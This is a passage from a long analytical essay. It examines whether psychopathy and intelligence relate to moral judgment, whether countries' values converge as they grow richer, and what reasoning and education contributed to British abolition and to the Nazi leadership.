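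*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 27 samples totalling 4,376 people. It found a correlation of 0.14 between psychopathy and unusual moral judgment, which accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation. The correlation was 0.16 for dilemmas and 0.10 for tests based on Kohlberg's stages, though the second figure could have been due to chance. The overall correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones. That difference was not quite statistically significant, but it suggests that the true correlation may be even smaller than 0.14.

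For the dilemmas, Marshall and colleagues counted willingness to sacrifice one person to save several as unusual. By that standard, the 22 per cent of philosophers who would push the man off the footbridge also have unusual moral judgment. A consequentialist who thinks five lives matter more than one gives the same answer as a man who doesn't mind pushing people.

More recently, researchers have tried to separate these two motives by varying whether an act does more good than harm and whether a moral rule forbids or requires it. They can then measure how much people's answers depend on the outcomes and how much on the rules. In these studies, people with more psychopathic traits give less weight to moral rules. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of the method, describes a study in which some participants said what they themselves found acceptable and others said what society would find acceptable.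 Psychopathic traits seemed to affect both sets of answers, so people with these traits may have a slightly worse grasp of society's standards as well as different standards of their own.

Ordinary dilemmas may also miss what is unusual about psychopaths. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that such dilemmas test abstract principles, which a person can apply without feeling anything. Its participants with psychopathic traits differed from the rest in how they judged acts that frighten other people. The effects of different parts of psychopathy may also cancel out. In *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study of offenders, the total checklist score had no link with moral decisions, but its separate parts were linked to those decisions in opposite directions.

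In a second analysis, Marshall and colleagues looked at how much people say different moral concerns matter to them. Psychopathy correlated at -0.26 with concern about harm and -0.17 with concern about fairness, as one would expect if psychopaths know the rules but care less about the people the rules protect. However, psychopathy questionnaires also ask about callousness, so part of this link may come from asking similar questions twice.

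### Reading other people

People with more psychopathic traits are slightly worse at telling what others are thinking or feeling. Song and colleagues combined 42 studies of 7,463 people, who did tasks such as working out what a character in a story believed or judging what someone was feeling from a photograph of their eyes. Psychopathy had a correlation of -0.13 with accuracy. The link was a little stronger for Factor 1, which includes manipulation, than for Factor 2.

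Psychopathic people also do worse on tests of emotional intelligence, which include problems about recognising, understanding and managing emotions. *The relationship between trait psychopathy and emotional intelligence* (Megías, Gómez-Leal and colleagues) reports a correlation of -0.21 in 13 studies of 2,401 people, most of them from outside prisons and clinics.

These links are small, so many psychopathic people read others well. Some who do badly may lack interest rather than ability. In 2018 the psychologist Lindsey Drayton and her colleagues found that psychopathic prisoners could take another person's point of view when the task required it, but were less likely to do so automatically. A swindler with this profile would notice a widow's loneliness when he could use it and overlook her distress the rest of the time.

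### The arguments against internalism and rationalism

The findings seem to show that people with normal moral knowledge can behave very immorally, which Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) call a puzzle. Philosophers have used this puzzle to argue against internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act wrong always brings some motivation not to do it. A psychopath who judges that robbing a pensioner is wrong, but robs her without any reluctance, would be a counterexample.

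The philosopher Shaun Nichols described a criminal of this kind to students, and most said he really understood that hurting others was wrong. Their answers suggest that the ordinary idea of a moral judgment does not require motivation, which is a problem for philosophers who think it does. The answers do not show that real psychopaths make such judgments.

The robbery also does not show that the psychopath felt no reluctance, since greed could have outweighed it. To refute internalism, a researcher would have to show that a psychopath's moral judgments do not motivate him at all, which none of the studies of dilemmas or rules measured.

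Nichols also cited psychopaths as evidence against moral rationalism, the view that moral judgment comes from reason. Relying on Blair's results, he argued that psychopaths reason as well as other people but cannot properly tell moral rules from conventions. They lack a normal emotional response to suffering, so he concluded, in line with Hume, that moral judgment depends on emotion as well as reason.

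These two arguments depend on opposite findings about psychopaths' moral judgments. The argument against internalism requires that psychopaths make moral judgments as competently as anyone else but are not motivated by them. Nichols's argument against rationalism requires that their moral judgments be impaired even though their reasoning is sound. The results of Aharoni and Cima support the first argument and undermine the second, while Blair's do the reverse.

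### Are the judgments sincere, and is the reasoning sound?

Internalists can reply that psychopaths only repeat what other people call wrong. A colour-blind driver can learn that the top traffic light is red without seeing red, and a psychopath might learn in the same way that robbery is "wrong". Levy argues that psychopaths' moral judgments lack the content that other people's have, even when the words are the same. Blair's finding that psychopaths rarely mentioned the victim's welfare fits this view.

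The reply works only if internalists can identify something besides motivation that the psychopath's judgment lacks. If they call it insincere just because he does not act on it, no case could count against their view. Levy's approach is more promising because researchers could test it, for example by asking psychopaths to judge unfamiliar harms that they could not have learned about from others.

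Defenders of rationalism often question whether psychopaths reason well. Jeanette Kennett argues that psychopaths have trouble treating anything but their current desires as a reason to act, even their own future interests. She contrasts them with autistic people, who may find it hard to read others' feelings but often care a great deal about doing what is right. She concludes, as Kant did, that a concern to act on reasons matters more to morality than empathy does. But people who have difficulty reading others' feelings can still care about them, so autistic people's conscientiousness may come from sympathy.

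Heidi Maibom likewise argues that psychopaths' practical reasoning is faulty, which would make them a poor example of sound reason without morality. She says they pursue goals without taking the necessary steps and fail to change course when things go badly. In a 1987 experiment by the psychologist Joseph Newman and his colleagues, prisoners played a card game in which the chance of winning steadily fell. Psychopaths kept playing longer than other prisoners and lost more money.

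But bad planning does not explain callousness. Many people gamble away their wages or forget to pay their rent and are still kind to their neighbours. Kennett's and Maibom's descriptions also fit impulsive people who score high on Factor 2 better than cold, careful people who score high only on Factor 1. Kennett and Maibom would find it much harder to explain a man who cheated his business partners for thirty years, never lost his temper and retired rich, and prison studies are most likely to miss psychopaths like him.

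Jarkko Jalava, Stephanie Griffiths and Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen think the data are too weak for any of these arguments. Jalava and Griffiths say philosophers have relied on a few striking studies and clinical stories and ignored contrary results. In a 2020 review, the three found no consistent, well-replicated evidence that psychopaths' moral judgment is impaired. The small correlations that Marshall and colleagues found largely support that conclusion, though the newer dilemma research suggests that some differences appear with better tests. Their criticism also applies to the claim that psychopaths judge normally but do not care, since a series of null results from small studies cannot establish that either.

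### What survives on each reading

If some psychopaths make competent moral judgments and feel nothing, internalism is false and externalism is true. One well-documented case would be enough, even though most psychopaths are different.

If psychopaths do not make real moral judgments, they are not a counterexample to internalism. But then people with normal IQs can go through life without making any real moral judgments, so general intelligence would not be enough to produce moral judgment, let alone good conduct.

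On Kennett's and Maibom's view, fully rational people might still have to be moral. But being rational in their sense includes taking one's own future seriously and recognising that other people's interests count. A person can score well on an IQ test and fail to do these things, so a high score would be little evidence that someone is rational in this sense.

If the data are too weak to show how psychopaths judge right and wrong, philosophers should stop using them as evidence for or against either theory. The weak link between psychopathy and intelligence would still stand, because it comes from tests of tens of thousands of people and does not depend on how psychopaths make those judgments. More intelligent people are on average very slightly less psychopathic, but the difference is so small that IQ is almost useless for predicting whether someone will care about others.

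## Whether societies' moral views converge as they grow richer and better educated

Over the past two centuries, every country has outlawed slavery, and almost all have given women the vote. Most societies have also become richer and sent more children to school. If learning leads people towards the same moral views, the effect might show up in the history of whole societies even if it is hard to see in individuals.

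People often call such changes moral progress. They may mean that people behave better, hold better moral beliefs, or care about more of those their actions affect. Any of these can happen without the others. A government may outlaw forced labour but do nothing about the farms that use it, and a city's murder rate may fall because ambulances arrive sooner, even though its residents are as violent as before.

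Calling a change progress also assumes a moral standard. Someone who thinks divorce is often justified will see growing acceptance of it as progress, while a strict Catholic will see decline. People who judge the past by their own views will nearly always find progress, because the changes they are judging produced those views. Convergence is easier to study, since researchers can measure whether countries' answers are getting closer together without deciding which answers are right.

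### Three arguments that learning improves morality

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that societies have become more liberal because liberalism is correct. He uses "liberalism" to mean a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects the dignity of the individual and opposes needless coercion and violence. He points to the decline of murder, torture, slavery, racial segregation and colonial rule, and to the spread of democracy from no countries in 1800 to about half of all countries. He finds it hard to think of any issue on which attitudes have become less liberal.

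On this account, a few people in each generation are slightly less biased than their neighbours and notice some of their society's moral mistakes. They seldom move far from the opinions they grew up with. John Locke, for example, argued for religious toleration but would not extend it to atheists. Huemer thinks reformers tend to win because they argue better, and because intelligent, reflective people are more likely to become writers, professors or political leaders. The next generation then grows up with less biased views and can notice mistakes that the earlier reformers missed.

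Huemer compares this with science. The ancient Egyptians and the Iroquois had different stories about the origin of the world, but astronomers in Egypt and Venezuela now agree on the age of the Earth. He argues that biological evolution is too slow to explain the liberal trend. Economic causes could explain single reforms, but he thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if unrelated causes had moved views on so many issues in the same direction.

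However, part of this mechanism would spread false beliefs equally well. If most writers and professors shared a mistaken moral opinion, their skill and position would help it prevail.

In *The Expanding Circle*, Singer argues that altruism began as a genetically based drive to protect relatives and community members and later became an ethic that people consciously choose. In his Project Syndicate column *Are Humans Getting Better?*, he says that moral concern widened from the tribe to the nation, then to the race, to all human beings and finally to animals. The longer text in Shine compares reason to an escalator because it can take people somewhere they never expected to go. Once people see that outsiders resemble them in relevant ways, excluding them can seem arbitrary.

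But reasoning alone does not settle which resemblances are relevant. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, agrees with Huemer that extending moral concern to more beings requires a moral premise as well as logic. A demand for consistency can also narrow people's concern. A dog owner who condemns dog fighting but eats factory-farmed meat could become consistent by giving up factory-farmed meat or by no longer condemning dog fighting.

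*Decline of Violence* (Pinker, 2011) gives rising intelligence a more direct role. James Flynn found that IQ scores rose throughout the twentieth century everywhere he looked. A typical person of 1910 would score about 70 by today's standards. People improved mostly at abstract reasoning, such as saying what a pound and an inch have in common. Pinker thinks longer schooling was one of the main causes.

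Pinker suggests that practice in abstract thinking helped people look beyond their own group's point of view. Anyone who objects to being hurt has to give a reason, and the same reason applies when they hurt somebody else. He called this possible link between rising IQ scores and better morals a "moral Flynn effect". According to Reason's *Are We Becoming Morally Smarter?*, however, he said only that "the idea is not crazy".

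As evidence, Pinker says that people who reason better commit fewer violent crimes, cooperate more in experiments and have more liberal attitudes, and that better-educated countries have fewer civil wars. But differences between people alive at the same time may not explain changes over a century. *Testing Moral Progress* gives the economic example that rich people save more than poor people in the same society, but rich societies do not save more than poor ones. Pinker also says that the rise in scores was not a rise in general intelligence, which is what much of the research on individuals measures.

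The rise in test scores that Flynn found also came too late to explain why most European states abolished judicial torture and slavery, which they did before psychologists invented IQ tests. In the United States and much of western Europe, violent crime increased between the 1960s and the early 1990s while test scores were still rising. Better reasoning may have reduced violence, but other causes must have mattered more at times.

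### Violence, slavery, executions and equal rights

The long decline in violence is well supported, although its size is uncertain. Huemer reports that Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 in recent times, a twelvefold drop. Pinker says that European rates fell at least thirtyfold. The two estimates may differ because they cover different countries. Pinker also estimates that about 15 per cent of people in societies without a state died violently, five times the share killed by war, genocide and man-made famine in the twentieth century. Estimates for stateless societies are much less certain than murder records. Huemer's estimates for them come from seven societies that anthropologists studied and sixteen archaeological sites.

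Legal reforms are easier to date than changes in behaviour. Slavery is now illegal everywhere, but Hopster notes that it is still widespread. European courts once sentenced people to death for offences as minor as stealing cabbages. More than two-thirds of countries have now abolished the death penalty in law or in practice, although China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United States still execute people.

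Some countries have also reversed reforms. After the Taliban returned to power in Afghanistan in 2021, they closed secondary schools to girls. Huemer's figures end by about 2013, and Hopster wrote six years later that some countries had clearly become less committed to liberal values over the previous decade. Hopster still accepts a general liberal trend but thinks it is less robust than Huemer suggests. A few reversals would not refute Huemer, who expects progress only over centuries. But if he can attribute every reversal to bias, it is hard to say what evidence would count against his view.

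### What the World Values Survey measures

Laws are an imperfect guide to moral opinion, because a government can ban something that most citizens still accept. The World Values Survey (WVS) provides more direct evidence. Since 1981, researchers have completed seven waves of interviews around the world, and an eighth runs from 2024 to 2026. For each wave, they draw a new sample in each participating country, meant to represent everyone aged 18 or over who lives in a private home there.

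Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed answers from 406,185 people in the 76 countries that took part in the survey at least twice between 1981 and 2022. They used the 40 questions about values that appeared in all seven waves. For some questions, people rated from 1 to 10 how justifiable they found things such as divorce or cheating on taxes. For others, they chose up to five qualities that children should learn. Jackson and Medvedev converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, averaged them for each country, and used the standard deviation of these averages to measure how much countries differed.

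Countries moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. They diverged most on emancipative values, which favour individual freedom over obedience to the group. Between the first and last waves, the spread in countries' answers increased by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94 per cent on prostitution, 61 per cent on euthanasia and 42 per cent on the importance of obedience in children. Divorce, suicide and abortion were also among the seven questions on which countries diverged most.

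Across all 40 questions, the change was much smaller. On a scale from 0 to 1, a country's average distance from the middle of the world's answers grew by about 0.003 per wave, or about 0.02 over the whole period. The large percentages may also partly reflect changes in which countries took part. One of Jackson and Medvedev's analyses included only 11 countries from the first wave but 52 from the last. When they followed the same 33 countries from the 1990s to the 2010s, they still found divergence between the 1990s and the 2000s, but no clear change afterwards.

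### Moving in the same direction but further apart

Countries can all become more liberal while the differences between them grow. Between 2000 and 2020, the average rating of how justifiable homosexuality is rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Both moved in the direction Huemer expects, but the gap between them grew by half. If Hong Kong is on the same path as Canada but moving more slowly, the gap should eventually close, because Canada's score cannot rise above 1.

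Other countries moved in opposite directions. The share of Australians who thought obedience an important quality in children fell from 39 to 18 per cent, while in Pakistan it rose from 32 to 49 per cent. Average support for the emancipative values on which countries diverged most rose in Europe, Oceania and the Americas but stayed about the same in Asia and Africa. A delay could explain why some countries have not changed yet, but not why Pakistan moved in the opposite direction from Australia.

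An earlier analysis by the political scientist Christian Welzel supports Huemer more. According to *Cultures and Persons*, it found that emancipative values had risen in almost all the countries studied, fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. Faster change in countries that were already more liberal would also widen the gap between countries. So the surveys provide some evidence that countries are moving in a common liberal direction, but none that their moral views have already become more alike.

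Jackson and Medvedev conclude that values converged within regions while diverging worldwide. Their evidence is that geographical closeness became a better predictor of similar values. Its standardised coefficient, which measures the strength of the link, rose from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the last. But this could also happen if regions moved apart while the differences inside each region stayed the same. They also cite research that found European Union member states' values had become more similar, which is more direct evidence of regional convergence.

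Disagreement within countries grew in some and shrank in others. Countries whose citizens agreed more with one another tended to differ more from the rest of the world. People in Sweden and Norway largely accept divorce and abortion, while people in China and Ghana have come to agree on different values.

### Rival explanations of liberal change

Moral views could become more liberal for several reasons besides the discovery of moral truth. Each would produce a different pattern:

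| Main cause | When and where views should change |
|---|---|
| Wealth and security | After incomes rise, in every region, with reversals when life becomes less secure |
| Trade | Mostly among countries that trade heavily with one another |
| Imitation of powerful countries | In whatever direction those countries take, and less once they lose prestige |
| Selection of institutions | When states with certain institutions conquer or outlast others, whether or not people prefer those institutions |
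| Pressure from excluded groups | First for groups that can organise, and last for foreigners and animals |
| Argument | After people hear good arguments, even if accepting them brings no benefit |

The survey evidence is strongest for wealth. In every wave, countries with similar incomes had similar values. *Cultures and Persons* reports that, in Welzel's study of 49 countries, growing wealth predicted more emancipative values, but these values also predicted growing wealth. Welzel had to estimate some of the changes in values because many countries had missed the early waves.

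Huemer objects that aristocrats in earlier centuries were rich and secure but not at all liberal. One possible answer, from *Testing Moral Progress*, is that a whole society's wealth can have effects that one person's wealth does not. A duke surrounded by poor farmers did not live in a rich society, as a modern accountant does, even if both had plenty to eat.

But the effect of wealth varies from place to place. Jackson and Medvedev found that richer countries in Europe had more distinctive values, but found no clear link between wealth and distinctiveness in Asia or Africa. Income per person in Hong Kong and Canada rose from about $25,000 to $50,000 over the same 20 years, while their views on homosexuality moved further apart. Some Middle Eastern countries have become more religious as they grew richer. Wealth may make liberal values more likely only where people already have some attachment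 to them.

The evidence for trade is less direct, because the research that Jackson and Medvedev cite did not measure moral opinions. In that research, members of the same trading bloc became more alike economically and politically, while countries in different blocs did not. In Jackson and Medvedev's own analysis, a country's level of globalisation did not predict how unusual its values were.

Imitation better explains why culturally related countries resemble one another. In *Shared Cultural Ancestry Predicts the Global Diffusion of Democracy*, Kyritsis, Matthews and colleagues (2022) studied 221 modern and historical nations over as much as 200 years. They found that nations with related languages had similar records on democracy, especially in the last 50 years, and that shared religious ancestry had more recently become important too. Jackson and Medvedev also cite a study in which better-educated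 people around the world were culturally closer to Americans. This might be because schools teach people to reason towards liberal conclusions or because they pass on Western ideas.

Competition between societies has not always favoured liberal ones. Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, describes how early farming societies, which were hierarchical and warlike, destroyed or absorbed more equal groups of hunter-gatherers. The farmers won because they could feed more people, including soldiers. In the twentieth century, the defeat of Nazi Germany and the collapse of the Soviet Union helped liberal values spread. If military success does not show that the early farmers' values were right, it cannot support modern liberal values either.

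Cofnas thinks much of the liberal trend came from people demanding better treatment for themselves. Black Americans led much of the civil rights movement, and women fought for women's rights. Each success encouraged other groups to make similar demands. He adds that peace and prosperity make people more sensitive to violence and more sympathetic to others. He argues that neither process requires anyone to discover a moral truth.

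This explanation fits the limits of people's concern for foreigners. In a 2017 survey of likely American voters, 57 per cent thought the government spent too much on foreign aid, which was less than 1 per cent of the federal budget. The growth in concern for animals is harder to explain this way, because animals cannot campaign for themselves. Sympathy may explain some of that concern, but the classroom experiments on meat suggest that argument can contribute too.

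These causes can also work together. A good argument for letting women vote may persuade few legislators until women have jobs, money and organisations of their own. The campaign against slavery, which had to overcome powerful economic interests, may also have needed more than good arguments.

### Why countries are not independent observations

If many countries had separately reached the same moral conclusion, their agreement would need a common explanation. If ten countries each independently had an even chance of becoming more or less liberal, the chance that all ten would move in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 500. But if they formed two independent blocs whose members always moved together, the chance would be 2 × (1/2)², or 1 in 2.

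Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) warn that ties of geography and ancestry between nations make false positives more common in international comparisons, a difficulty known as Galton's problem. In a reply to critics, they say that most studies of national values and economic indicators don't try to correct for it. Jackson and Medvedev corrected for it by allowing for similarities between neighbouring countries, and still found divergence.

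Huemer's argument is more vulnerable, because it depends on how unlikely so many changes were to coincide. Hopster points out that the changes influenced one another. The American Revolution inspired the French one, India's independence movement encouraged others, and governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights after a war that had affected most of them. Campaigners against slavery, racism and the oppression of women also borrowed one another's arguments. The changes are therefore much less of a coincidence than the number of countries and issues suggests.

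A view that spreads through contact between societies can still be true. Most countries learned from scientists elsewhere that the Earth is 4.5 billion years old, though they could check the scientists' evidence. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* argues that moral views can converge through causes other than reasoning, so moral realists need separate evidence that people came to agree for the right reasons.

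Nomadic hunter-gatherers come closer to independent cases, because groups in the Amazon and the Australian outback had no contact with one another. According to Cofnas, every such society on record stopped men from giving orders to other men and required people to share meat from large animals. These groups had no wealth or schools. Cofnas thinks most of the men did not want to be bullied and banded together against anyone who tried. Women usually had less say, and many groups were constantly at war with their neighbours.

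## What reasoning and education contributed to abolition and to Nazi rule

National averages do not show who changed their minds or why. Two well-documented episodes give a closer view, but they seem to support opposite conclusions. A campaign that drew on moral argument led Britain, the world's largest slave-trading country, to give up the trade and later to free the people its colonists had enslaved. In Germany, which had some of the world's best universities, men with law degrees and doctorates organised the murder of about six million Jews.

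### From Quaker protest to emancipation

Educated people defended slavery for much longer than they attacked it. Aristotle argued that some people are slaves by nature, although he knew that others thought slavery unjust. The philosopher Julia Jorati shows that many philosophers of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries accepted some version of his theory, which Europeans commonly applied to Black and indigenous people. She writes in The Page 99 Test (2023), a blog about books, that this argument was still central to debates about slavery in the eighteenth century.

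Lawyers also defended slavery with an argument from Roman law. They claimed that a captor who could have killed a prisoner in a just war did him a favour by enslaving him instead. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown says in *Making Sense of Moral Change* that this idea came to seem ridiculous in the middle of the eighteenth century, so criticism did remove one respectable excuse for slavery.

The first organised opposition to slavery came from the Quakers, a Protestant group that rejected war and had no fixed creed. They had owned slaves since they first arrived in America. In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, objected that slaveholding broke the Golden Rule, but the Quaker meetings that received the protest did nothing. Philadelphia's Quakers did not ban members from owning slaves until 1776. Brown thinks the objectors eventually won partly because Quakers had no hierarchy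 that could silence them, and partly because giving up slaves became a way to show one was a proper Quaker.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1772 | An English court rules that an owner cannot force James Somerset, an enslaved man, to leave the country |
| 1787 | Campaigners in London, most of them Quakers, form a committee to abolish the slave trade |
| 1792 | The House of Commons votes to end the trade gradually, but the House of Lords does not agree |
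| 1807 | Parliament bans the slave trade |
| 1823 | A new society campaigns for gradual emancipation, and enslaved people rebel in Demerara, now part of Guyana |
| 1831 | Enslaved people rebel in Jamaica |
| 1833 | Parliament votes to end slavery in the West Indies and some other colonies, and to compensate the owners |
| 1838 | Former slaves no longer have to work for their old owners as "apprentices" |

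The campaigners appealed to both religion and natural rights. According to Boston Review, a member of Parliament who tried to ban the slave trade in 1776 called it contrary to the laws of God and the rights of man. Campaigners also made the facts hard to ignore, for example by printing a diagram of a slave ship with 454 people packed into its hold.

University study helped make at least one person an abolitionist. In 1785 the vice-chancellor of Cambridge set a Latin essay competition on whether it was lawful to enslave people against their will. Thomas Clarkson, a student, entered to win the prize, and what he read disturbed him so much that he spent much of his life campaigning against slavery. Brown considers him the most important person in the English abolition movement.

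Bell-Romero (2025), in *Those who wish to see the Slave System decline*, finds that men from Cambridge, Clarkson's university, took every side of the debate after 1807, and that most of its abolitionists wanted to end slavery gradually. In 1824 the student debating society voted against the West Indian planters by only 78 to 55. Lord Melbourne won a prize as a student for a speech that looked forward to freeing the slaves, but called abolition a "great folly" after he became prime minister. Elizabeth Heyrick, a Quaker schoolteacher who as a woman could not have studied at Cambridge, published a demand for immediate abolition in 1824, before most Cambridge graduates had come to that view, which is now the ordinary one.

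### Why Parliament acted when it did

By the mid-eighteenth century, most Britons already thought slavery immoral because it violated a basic right to liberty, according to Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999). Yet no significant group wanted to do anything about it until the early 1780s. Brown compares this with people today who know that eating meat is cruel and eat it anyway, as many of the American ethicists did. Moral argument may have been necessary for abolition, but it does not explain the delay between belief and action.

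Brown's explanation is partly political. While the British and colonial elites were united, they all profited from keeping quiet about slavery. When they fell out in the 1770s, Americans blamed British slave merchants and the British blamed American plantation owners, which turned slavery into a political issue. Brown thinks the American Revolution made the abolition campaign possible but did not cause it. He also rejects the idea that modern industry was bound to end slavery, and thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century.

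The campaigners' motives were mixed too. Brown believes that every opponent of slavery except the Quaker teacher Anthony Benezet had some other purpose that mattered at least as much. Clarkson, for example, wanted to make a name for himself. Brown doesn't consider this insincere, since a person can be horrified by slavery and also hope to become famous for ending it.

Some historians have looked for an economic motive for abolition. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that the sugar colonies were declining and that abolition suited British capitalists. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that Britain gave up the slave trade while it was still valuable. The figures in Kaufmann and Pape's article support Drescher. British ships carried 52 per cent of the people transported as slaves between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805–1806. Both shares were rising.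 By 1850 Britain's share of sugar had fallen to 15 per cent.

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain's campaign against the slave trade cost about 1.8 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and that about 5,000 people died in it, many of them sailors who caught diseases off West Africa. Patrols, diplomacy and compensation for slave owners account for only 0.14 percentage points of this cost. Nearly all the rest is trade that British merchants lost and the higher price British consumers paid for sugar. The total therefore depends heavily on what would have happened if Britain had kept trading in slaves, which nobody can know precisely.

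Even the more certain costs were large, and people knew about them. Parliament expected that paying slave owners £20 million would require a 4 per cent rise in taxes for ten years. In Sheffield, 769 cutlers had petitioned against the slave trade in 1789, even though they said they expected to lose exports to Africa. Members of Parliament later tried to end the expensive naval patrols. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes research by Gwee and Tan, who found that principled opposition to the slave trade was the main factor explaining votes to keep the patrols.

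Kaufmann and Pape trace the willingness to pay mainly to religion. Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, formed the core of the movement. They believed that God would punish the nation for its sins, and they saw slavery as part of the same corruption as the aristocracy and the established Church. The three largest Dissenting groups made up only about 3.5 per cent of adults in 1807, but circumstances gave them powerful allies. In 1807 the ruling elite wanted to improve its reputation, and in 1832 the Whigs needed Dissenters' support to win an election and reform Parliament. On this account, many abolitionists opposed slavery, as most people now do, because of religious beliefs that most people now reject and that an atheist, however intelligent, would not have held.

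Economic interests still mattered, though not in the way Williams thought. Figueroa and Fouka (2023), in *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, studied about 12,000 petitions against slavery and the slave trade from 1788 to 1833. In 1833 alone, about a fifth of British men over 15 signed one. Places that industrialised sent more petitions. Manufacturers were the largest group of signatories on one surviving petition from Manchester, and they tended to sign early.

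Manufacturers had little to lose from abolition. Only one manufacturer in Parliament had links to a plantation, compared with 30 per cent of the members with merchant interests. But such links do not explain all the votes. Just 7 per cent of members with noble titles had them, yet nobles were if anything less favourable to abolition than merchants. Figueroa and Fouka point to a difference in values, since manufacturers spoke more about harm and fairness, even in debates on other subjects, and nobles spoke about them less. Differences in education did not explain why manufacturers voted against slavery more often.

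Industry therefore seems to have given more power to people who had liberal values and could afford to act on them. A moral view can spread through a country's politics in this way even if few of its opponents change their minds.

### Enslaved people and the biases of the powerful

Britons mostly debated slavery without the people who had experienced it. One exception was Olaudah Equiano, a former slave who published a widely read autobiography in 1789. But Brown says abolitionists hardly ever asked enslaved people what they wanted. Most supporters of emancipation thought freed people would first have to learn the value of wages, according to *Damon's Case and the Meaning of British Antislavery*.

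In 2014 the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson used the history of abolition to argue that moral inquiry goes wrong when only the powerful take part. Blunden and Lane (2024) set out her reasons in *Vindicating universalism*. A ruling group can exclude inconvenient views or make them sound unreasonable. It can also impose its opinions on everyone else, and so comes to see them as natural or obvious. More reasoning within the group does not correct these biases, because the group never hears the missing evidence. In the abstract of a talk at Ohio State University, Anderson says that people learned moral lessons about slavery through contention, meaning open challenges to the existing order.

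Anderson's example is John Newton, a slave trader who later became a clergyman and wrote "Amazing Grace". The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* recounts that he was deeply religious but had no scruples about the trade, and that he looked back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. The Jamaican courts illustrate her argument even better. *The Jamaica Slave Rebellion of 1831* (1968) describes how about 30,000 white people ruled ten times as many slaves and did not allow them to testify. A judge there could therefore have reasoned perfectly from what he heard in court and still known almost nothing about how owners treated their slaves.

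Enslaved people could make themselves heard by rebelling. In what is now Haiti, they defeated their French masters and founded an independent state in 1804. A rebellion in Jamaica began on 27 December 1831, and the British Parliament voted for emancipation less than two years later. Its leader, Samuel Sharpe, was an enslaved Baptist preacher who read about the British debate over slavery in newspapers. The revolt made further delay look dangerous, but the electoral reform of 1832 had also strengthened the abolitionists, so the timing does not show how much each contributed.

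Rebellion could also give people a reason to resist change. William Woodis Harvey, a missionary who had lived in Haiti, used the violence there to argue for gradual emancipation in a book he published as a Cambridge student. Hearing about the revolt did not by itself correct his view that Haitians were unfit to govern themselves.

Blunden and Lane's deeper objection is that leaving slaves out of the discussion is a bias only if their interests count equally, which defenders of natural slavery denied. Anderson's method therefore assumes a moral principle that it was supposed to help justify. The objection does not undermine her explanation of why planters got the facts wrong, since a person does not need to believe in equality to see that owners were unreliable judges of how kindly they treated slaves.

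### Educated men in the Nazi state

On 20 January 1942, fifteen senior officials met in a villa at Wannsee, Berlin, to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews. In *The Participants*, Jasch and Kreutzmüller report that ten of them had been to university and eight had doctorates, but that a doctorate in law or philosophy was considerably easier to get in the 1920s than today.

The Reich Security Main Office, which combined the Gestapo and criminal police with the SS intelligence service, organised much of the killing. The historian Michael Wildt studied 221 of its leaders. *Knowing No Limits*, Arndt's (2007) review of his book, reports that two-thirds had attended university and 50 per cent had doctorates. The second figure may refer only to the graduates, in which case about a third of the leaders had doctorates. The Hamburg Institute for Social Research's *Generation of the Unbound* describes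 these men as part of the ordinary middle-class elite, not failures from the margins of society.

Some of them also commanded Einsatzgruppen, mobile units that helped to murder about a million Jews, mostly by shooting. Otto Rasch, who ordered the massacre at Babyn Yar, outside Kyiv, had two doctorates. Franz Six was a professor at 28. Their postwar trial made the commanders look even better educated than they were as a group. *They Were All Chosen* (Gut, 2021) explains that the dock had only 24 seats for about 3,000 suspects, and that the prosecutor, Benjamin Ferencz, chose defendants partly for their education. Even so, the defendants included Erich Naumann, who had left school at 16, and Paul Blobel, a former stonemason and carpenter.

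Many educated people outside the police joined the Nazi party too. The historian Michael Kater estimated in 1989 that about 45 per cent of German doctors did. The party had about 8 million members by the end of the war, or roughly one German in ten, but that comparison overstates how much likelier doctors were to join, because the whole population includes children. Doctors also stood to gain jobs and patients when the regime drove out their Jewish colleagues.

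According to the philosopher Hans Sluga, almost half of the philosophers at German universities belonged to the Nazi party by 1940. The regime had already dismissed Jewish professors and political opponents, which raised the share of members among those who remained. Membership is also an imperfect guide to belief. Kurt Huber, who taught philosophy in Munich, joined in 1940 but later wrote a leaflet for the White Rose, a student resistance group, and the regime executed him in 1943.

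The American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave a German version of an IQ test to 21 leading Nazis on trial at Nuremberg. Their average score was 128, higher than about 97 per cent of people would get. The banker Hjalmar Schacht, whom the judges acquitted, scored highest at 143, and Julius Streicher, the publisher of a violently antisemitic newspaper, scored lowest at 106.

### Why counting degrees can mislead

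These figures do not show that intelligence or education made Germans more likely to become murderers. Governments mostly recruit university graduates to draft laws, manage budgets and run large offices. Jasch and Kreutzmüller note that law degrees were common in the top ranks of the civil service, as they are now. The people who organised the railways or public health would also have been much better educated than the average German.

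Graduates can be overrepresented among the organisers of a massacre even if education did not make them more likely to take part. Suppose a government has 1,000 senior officials, 670 of them with degrees, in a country where 3 per cent of adults have one. If it picks 100 of these officials, without regard to education, to organise a massacre, about 67 will be graduates. That share is far above the 3 per cent in the population, even though officials with and without degrees were equally likely to take part.

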